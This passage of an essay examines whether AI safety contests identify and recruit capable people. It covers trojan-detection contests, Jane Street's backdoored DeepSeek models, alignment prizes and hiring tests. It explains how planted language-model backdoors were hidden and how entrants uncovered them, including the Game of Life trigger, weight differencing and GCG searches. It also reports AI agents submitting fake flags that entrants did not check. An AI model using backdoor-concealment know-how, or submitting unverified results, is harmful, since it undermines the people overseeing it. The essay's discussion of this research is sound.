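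The Exness team seems closer to the kind of outsider a contest might discover, though its members were not beginners. They were Roman Smirnov, Pavel Pleskov and Nikita Benkovich, and Smirnov's address was at Exness, an online trading broker. They finished in the top three in four of the five tracks, places worth $12,500. Pleskov was already a grandmaster, the highest rank on the data-science contest site Kaggle. Someone with that much practice knows how to extract simple features from an unfamiliar dataset and avoid fitting a method too closely to the public test, and both skills would have helped here.

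Pleskov also co-wrote a 2023 paper on evasive trojans with seven others, including Mazeika, Hendrycks and other organisers. The paper describes the technique the organisers had used to make the contest's networks hard to detect. It is dated after the contest, so winning may well have led to the collaboration, although the work could have overlapped with the contest. Either way, Pleskov gained a safety publication with established researchers, which the prize alone did not promise. The publication does not show that he, Smirnov or Benkovich took a job in AI safety.

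In the 2023 challenge, Zygimantas Straznickas, T. Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar won a base-model division, which used the smaller model, and went on to do closely related research. In 2024 they published a method for finding readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a language model, which can help researchers work out what that part does. The method extends GCG, which links it clearly to the contest. However, Thompson and Sklar had already done research together, so the contest may have drawn an existing team towards safety, which is useful for the field, rather than found an unknown engineer.

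The 2022 winners received the co-authorship that the organisers had offered, in a volume of NeurIPS competition papers. For the 2023 competition, Mazeika (2023) told entrants in *TDC 2023 Update* that first-place teams had presented their methods at the workshop on 16 December and that a summary paper would appear in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings, but it is unclear whether it did. An entrant who needs a publication soon should probably write up their own method, as Suri did, without waiting for the organisers.

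### Jane Street's backdoored models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street set a similar problem on much larger models. It had planted backdoors in three language models, and offered $50,000 for the best attempts and write-ups by 1 April. Dwarkesh Patel advertised the contest in his podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and said the firm was not sure the task was possible.

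The three models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times the size of the larger model in the 2023 challenge. Entrants could download the weights, but few people own a computer that can run them. Jane Street therefore let entrants send prompts to the models over the internet and inspect their internal activity, within a daily limit. It also supplied a warm-up model with about 7 billion parameters. Unlike the 2023 contestants, entrants did not know what output they were looking for.

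*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account, reports the results Jane Street published afterwards. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words when given the first 15 digits of pi. Three people fully identified the backdoor in the first large model, and nobody did so for the second or third. Jane Street also listed several false positives, including replies in German from the third model.

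The first large model's trigger was a grid of the letter O and full stops, which stood for live and dead cells in Conway's Game of Life. Rules about neighbouring cells decide which cells live or die at each step. When the model received a bare grid, it counted each cell's neighbours and worked out the next step.

One person who found this backdoor was an astrophysicist by training and a self-described beginner. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, this entrant spent about a month studying the models' activity without success. On the last day, the entrant instead subtracted the original DeepSeek weights from the altered ones, found the main direction of the change in each layer and listed the tokens that pointed most strongly in that direction. In three early layers of the first model, many of those tokens contained an O or a full stop followed by an O.

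The entrant passed the list to Google's Gemini, along with the model's replies to prompts built from those tokens. After a few rounds, Gemini produced a strong hypothesis. Claude and a free version of ChatGPT had not found the pattern in similar lists. The entrant then checked the answer by giving the same grid to the second model, which tried to interpret it as a drawing. Adding "Solve this" before the grid also stopped the behaviour in the first model.

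AI clearly contributed to this result, but the entrant chose the comparison that produced the useful list. The entrant also warned against leaving too much of the research to Claude Code and other AI tools, but regretted even more spending the final hours and a few hundred euros on the other two models instead of writing a good report on the first, even though the contest rewarded write-ups.

Two friends with more engineering resources were less successful. As they describe in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, they had an AI agent send varied prompts to the models and report anything suspicious, then rented cloud computers and rewrote GCG to run on the full-size models. They found strings that made each model output a particular word, such as "Secret", over and over. They also ran sensible checks. In one, they searched for one model's word on another model, which worked much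 less well and made them more confident that the backdoors were real.

Their answer for the first model was nevertheless wrong, and Jane Street credited nobody with solving the other two in its results. As in 2023, a search that is good at forcing an output can find many triggers that nobody planted. The friends said they were unsure of their answers. Their work still shows that they can get a difficult algorithm running on a very large model, which would interest many AI safety employers.

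Jane Street may have had its own recruitment in mind. In *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, about an earlier puzzle, the firm told readers that anyone who could solve the puzzle had "a decent chance" of fitting in there. In September 2026, a sponsor's note in Patel (2026), *Ajeya Cotra*, advertised Jane Street's machine-learning internships at the web address that had hosted the backdoor contest. The firm did not say in either place that it used the contest to choose candidates. Any contestants it did hire would presumably work on trading systems, so a contest on a safety problem could just as easily lead a good engineer away from AI safety.

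## Do contests find good people and bring them into the field?

A contest can pick out capable people and still mislead an employer who treats every winner as a good candidate. In an invented example, 200 people enter a contest, and ten of them would make good hires. Thirty entrants win prizes, including seven of those ten. A random entrant has a 5% chance of being a good hire, while a prize winner has a 23% chance (7 in 30). A prize therefore gives the employer a lot of information, but 23 of the 30 winners are still wrong for the job, and three people who would make good hires won nothing.

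Now suppose that AI tools help more entrants reach the same standard, and the organisers reward everyone who does. Sixty people win, including nine of the ten good candidates, but a winner's chance of being a good hire falls to 15%. An employer who interviews every winner now needs nearly seven interviews to find each good candidate, up from about four.

Nobody knows the real numbers for ELK or the trojan contests, because organisers rarely learn how good the losers would have been at the job. Critics of contests mostly doubt particular parts of the calculation, starting with whether the ten good people enter at all.

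### Who enters

The AI Alignment Prize rewarded written work on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its first round, at the end of 2017, drew 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the round a success and tripled the planned prize money to $15,000 (*AI alignment prize winners and next round*, 2018). The next three rounds drew 37, 12 and 10 entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev then closed the prize because participation kept falling (*Announcement*).

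The number of entries fell even though the prize money per entry rose, from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, which had four prizes for ten entries. One commenter pointed out that better odds of winning should eventually have stopped the decline.

Others in the discussion offered more personal reasons. One entrant guessed that about 30 people had tried early on and then been discouraged because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could make. Others disliked competing with professionals who already had funding. An organiser thought that the novelty had worn off, that the prize had too little prestige, and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. The organiser also said that the project's main demand was on time, and admitted that running a project that wasn't growing was no fun.

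A commenter who looked through the 16 awards could not find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment, and said that all of them either already worked on alignment or had enough financial support to concentrate on it. One winner replied that this was wrong in their case. They had been researching molecule design and finishing coursework, and had developed the winning idea in their spare time, at perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months. A follow-up piece took about 13 hours.

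The reply shows that someone could win without working on alignment full time, although students have more flexible schedules than engineers. The winner had also developed the idea for an application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and later used it as a statistics project, and reusing work this way makes entering a contest much less risky.

The prize did produce some work that might not otherwise exist, though the example here comes from a researcher who already had a research agenda. They said that without the prize they would probably have delayed their essay on that agenda, or never written it, because they disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems.

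One defender of the prize thought a year was too short a trial, because people will plan a six-month project around a prize only if they expect it to still be offered when they finish. The defender wanted organisers to commit to several rounds in advance. Another commenter concluded that "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes" and suggested paying people to study and to mentor. The ELK contest received 197 entries, which shows that an open alignment contest can attract far more people than this prize did, at least when it has one well-explained problem, more money and organisers who answer questions.

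### Whether outsiders trust the judges

Employers will care about a judged prize only if they respect the judges. The AI Alignment Awards faced this objection as soon as they opened in 2022. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* invited anyone to compete for up to $100,000 by making progress on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI remains capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, the task of designing a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to cause the button to be pressed or prevent it from being pressed. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest.

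One critic found that the four judges had, between them, published one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference. The critic admired the judges, but expected more than 60% of the critic's labmates to conclude that alignment researchers either knew little about machine learning or looked down on academic research. Another critic, who was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, thought established researchers would be suspicious of the combination of large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle.

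The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about these particular problems, and that established researchers were not their main audience. They would have preferred precise scoring too, but thought that nobody had yet defined the core questions well enough for it.

According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, seven of the 118 entries won main prizes, worth $61,000 in total. That is about 6%, compared with 16% in the ELK contest. Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for two theorems on why useful agents tend to seek or avoid shutdown and a proposal for training agents that do neither.

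Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof that readers can check with very little need to trust the judges. The proof starts from two reasonable rules for an agent that should not care whether people shut it down. If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher average score. If one action scores higher than another both when shutdown happens and when it does not, the agent should prefer the higher-scoring action. The invented numbers below show how the two rules conflict.

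| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The first rule requires the agent to prefer A to B and C to D, and the second requires it to prefer B to C and D to A. Together these preferences form a cycle, so no agent with consistent preferences can follow both rules. Anyone can check this in a few minutes without knowing who Snyder or the judges are.

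Other prizes depended much more on the judges' opinions. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for an entry on goal misgeneralisation that the judge John Wentworth did not consider particularly promising as a proposal. Wentworth was impressed by how well Ruthenis understood one part of the problem, and an employer would learn more from that comment than from the size of the prize.

It is unclear how many winners were new to the field. One $6,000 prize went to a four-person team that had used language models to generate 154 sets of test questions. One of the four, Ethan Perez, was an adviser to the contest and took no share of the money.

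### Cancelled and completed prizes

Entrants also risk a contest being cancelled before they finish. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, offered at least $100,000 for ideas for benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and planned to accept entries until August 2023. The money came through the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. The Center cancelled the prize, apparently because it had lost the funding. Most entrants probably lost little, since the contest asked for only a brief write-up, but anyone who had built a full benchmark lost their chance at the money.

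OscarD advises organisers to set up a prize through a reputable funder that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. Schmidt Sciences sponsored the Center for AI Safety's next attempt, SafeBench, which ran to completion. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 entries and eight winners, three of whom received $50,000 each and five $20,000 each.

Few of the winners look like newcomers whom the contest discovered. One first prize went to AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents. Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition* describes it as joint work with ETH Zurich, and the team had already presented it at NeurIPS. Another first prize went to Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security tasks for AI systems. According to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, government institutes and Anthropic were already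 using it. The law student who helped build Cybench had an unusual background for this work, but worked with a Stanford research team.

SafeBench's rules made this outcome likely. A team could submit any paper it had published since the contest opened, so it could win $50,000 for work it would have done anyway. The prize may still have encouraged some teams to choose safety over another subject. An engineer working alone, without a publication, was competing against teams with finished conference papers.

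### Paying afterwards or in advance

OscarD's case for paying after the work is done depends on the winner being hard to predict, the answer being easy to check, and the prize getting publicity. Publicity matters because a boost to someone's reputation can draw out more effort than the money alone. OscarD doubts that anyone can yet specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, but is more hopeful about prizes for devices that verify how companies use their computing power.

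Prizes also give competitors a reason to hide early results, useful tools and failed ideas from one another, so several teams may repeat the same work. OscarD suggests awarding smaller prizes during the contest for partial results and promising failures, on condition that entrants share them. This would also give beginners something to show before the final ranking.

Austin, who had praised prizes for finding talent, replied that people who like prizes underestimate the work of getting good entries, because organisers have to chase likely entrants, make it easy to take part and give fast feedback. Austin added that prizes can help with visas, which could matter more than the money to an engineer who wants to move abroad.

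In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to estimate how much research a far larger alignment prize would attract. Its middle guess was about 175,000 hours if the contest succeeded. At that level, a $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 an hour, and a $100 million prize that attracted the same work would cost about $570. These figures are very rough, because the author spent only 16 hours on the investigation and based the guess on the Millennium Prizes in mathematics, which have far more prestige.

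Hours spent on contests may be worth less than hours worked by people already in the field. High salaries would secure nearly full-time work, whereas a prize might attract ten hours of a person's attention. A colleague of the author suspected that people attracted by money may not be the best researchers, since those with established computing careers already earn well and would find it costly to switch.

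Small contests look much cheaper, going by the rough figure of $46 an hour for ELK. MATS's $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks comes to about $31 an hour at 40 hours a week, before housing, computing and mentors' time. The two may therefore cost a funder about the same per hour, but MATS fellows know they will be paid and have a mentor throughout, while most ELK entrants worked for nothing. Paying people in advance is probably the better way to train them. A contest makes more sense for choosing whom to train, provided that funders can still learn something about the entrants from the results.

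### AI help and the leaderboard

Computer security has had open contests for much longer than AI safety. In a capture-the-flag contest, players attack deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden string, the flag, and software checks the answer. One of the largest, Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF, drew 14,286 participants in 2026. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared six years of picoCTF results.

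| Year | Hard problems solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th | Teams finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

In 2026 the top 50 teams all solved every problem, so they differed only in speed. The median time before someone first solved a hard problem fell from about 40 minutes to five. Nearly half of active first-time entrants solved at least one hard problem, compared with 20% to 26% in most earlier years.

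Kearns and colleagues could not see who had used AI. They considered easier problems, leaked answers and stronger competitors as other explanations, but found AI the most plausible. The speed is good evidence for this, because leaks usually produce a later burst of solutions from weaker teams. AI systems were also already close to this level. Anthropic's *Cyber competitions* reports that Claude came 297th of 10,460 teams in picoCTF 2025 and solved 32 of its 41 problems.

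It is less clear whether players still learn from the contest. Before AI tools were common, 84% of returning players improved their percentile, but after 2023 only 41% did. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a player can get better and still fall in percentile if others improve faster.

Some entrants did not read what their AI agents produced. The agents found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them. A few entrants then complained about being disqualified, and others asked the organisers to get the websites taken down.

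Kabir (2026), who played for a leading international team until the end of 2025, describes the same change in *The CTF scene is dead* and thinks contest results now mean much less for recruiting. A team can start one AI agent per problem, wait an hour and work on whatever the agents have not solved. Rules against AI are almost impossible to enforce online, and teams that obey them fall behind. Kabir worries most about beginners, who feel pressure to use AI before they have learned to solve the problems themselves.

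Money also matters more now. The security firm OtterSec complains in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that the usual leaderboards in capture-the-flag (CTF) contests increasingly measure how much AI a team can afford to run. It is sponsoring fewer of these contests and paying for new formats, but does not want to ban AI. The Anti-BAD Challenge limits computing only for the program a team submits, so a richer team can still spend more on AI while developing it.

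Machine-learning contests face the same problem, since many of them require entrants to write faster or more accurate code. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. An entrant's result can also depend heavily on which model they use. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This was a pilot on a single task, but in a similar contest a good engineer could finish several places lower because they used the older model.

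### Contests as hiring tests

Employers have had to rethink their own tests for the same reason. From early 2024, Anthropic asked applicants for performance-engineering jobs to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and let them use AI. Hume, who designed the test, writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that over 1,000 people completed it and dozens got jobs.

Hume also describes how some of the people hired did afterwards, which ARC's prize results and the trojan contest paper do not. One early applicant scored far above everyone else and, soon after starting work, found a way around a bug that was holding up a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and Anthropic was confident in hiring them because of their scores. This is good evidence that a well-designed task can find good engineers with little on their CVs. However,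 Hume designed the test being judged and has no comparable information about the applicants it turned away, so nobody knows how many good engineers it missed.

Claude Opus 4 then beat most applicants within the time limit. Hume wrote a harder version, and a few months later Opus 4.5 matched its best human score. The third version uses odd puzzles with a tiny set of instructions and no debugging tools, because Hume wants to see how candidates decide which tools to build. Early scores fit well with the quality of candidates' past work, though Hume regrets that the test no longer resembles the job.

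Anthropic released the original test as an open challenge with no time limit. Anyone whose program ran in fewer than 1,487 steps, Claude's best result when Opus 4.5 came out, could submit their code and a CV. But Hume also lists a later run in which Opus 4.5 needed only 1,363. An entrant with enough computing power could therefore pass by letting the model work for many hours, and the recruiter would have to find out what the person had contributed.

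Interviews are one way to test entrants' understanding. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* tells candidates not to use AI in live interviews unless the company says otherwise. In a 2025 contest to make AI agents misbehave, Gray Swan (2025) and the UK AI Security Institute offered fast-tracked interviews to the top ten entrants, which seems a sensible use of a leaderboard.

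Some contest tasks still reveal a lot about an entrant on their own. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Contests like SafeBench, where entrants decide what is worth measuring, should therefore reveal more about a person than contests to write faster code. So should ELK-style contests, where entrants have to find the flaw in an argument, although AI models are improving at this kind of work too.

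Organisers can also change the tasks they set. Kearns and colleagues suggest written or spoken explanations, exercises in finding the errors in a wrong answer, and problems where the first plausible answer is not enough. Jane Street's backdoor challenge was of the last kind, and people with impressive tools fell for false positives. AI can also write fluent explanations, so a live conversation is harder to fake than a report.

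Even a short conversation with each winner could make it much easier to identify good hires. In the invented example, the organisers could call all 60 winners for half an hour each and ask why they chose their method and what else they tried. If eight of the nine good candidates and ten of the other 51 winners gave convincing answers, the organisers would be left with 18 people, eight of whom (44%) would make good hires. The calls would take 30 hours of an expert's time.
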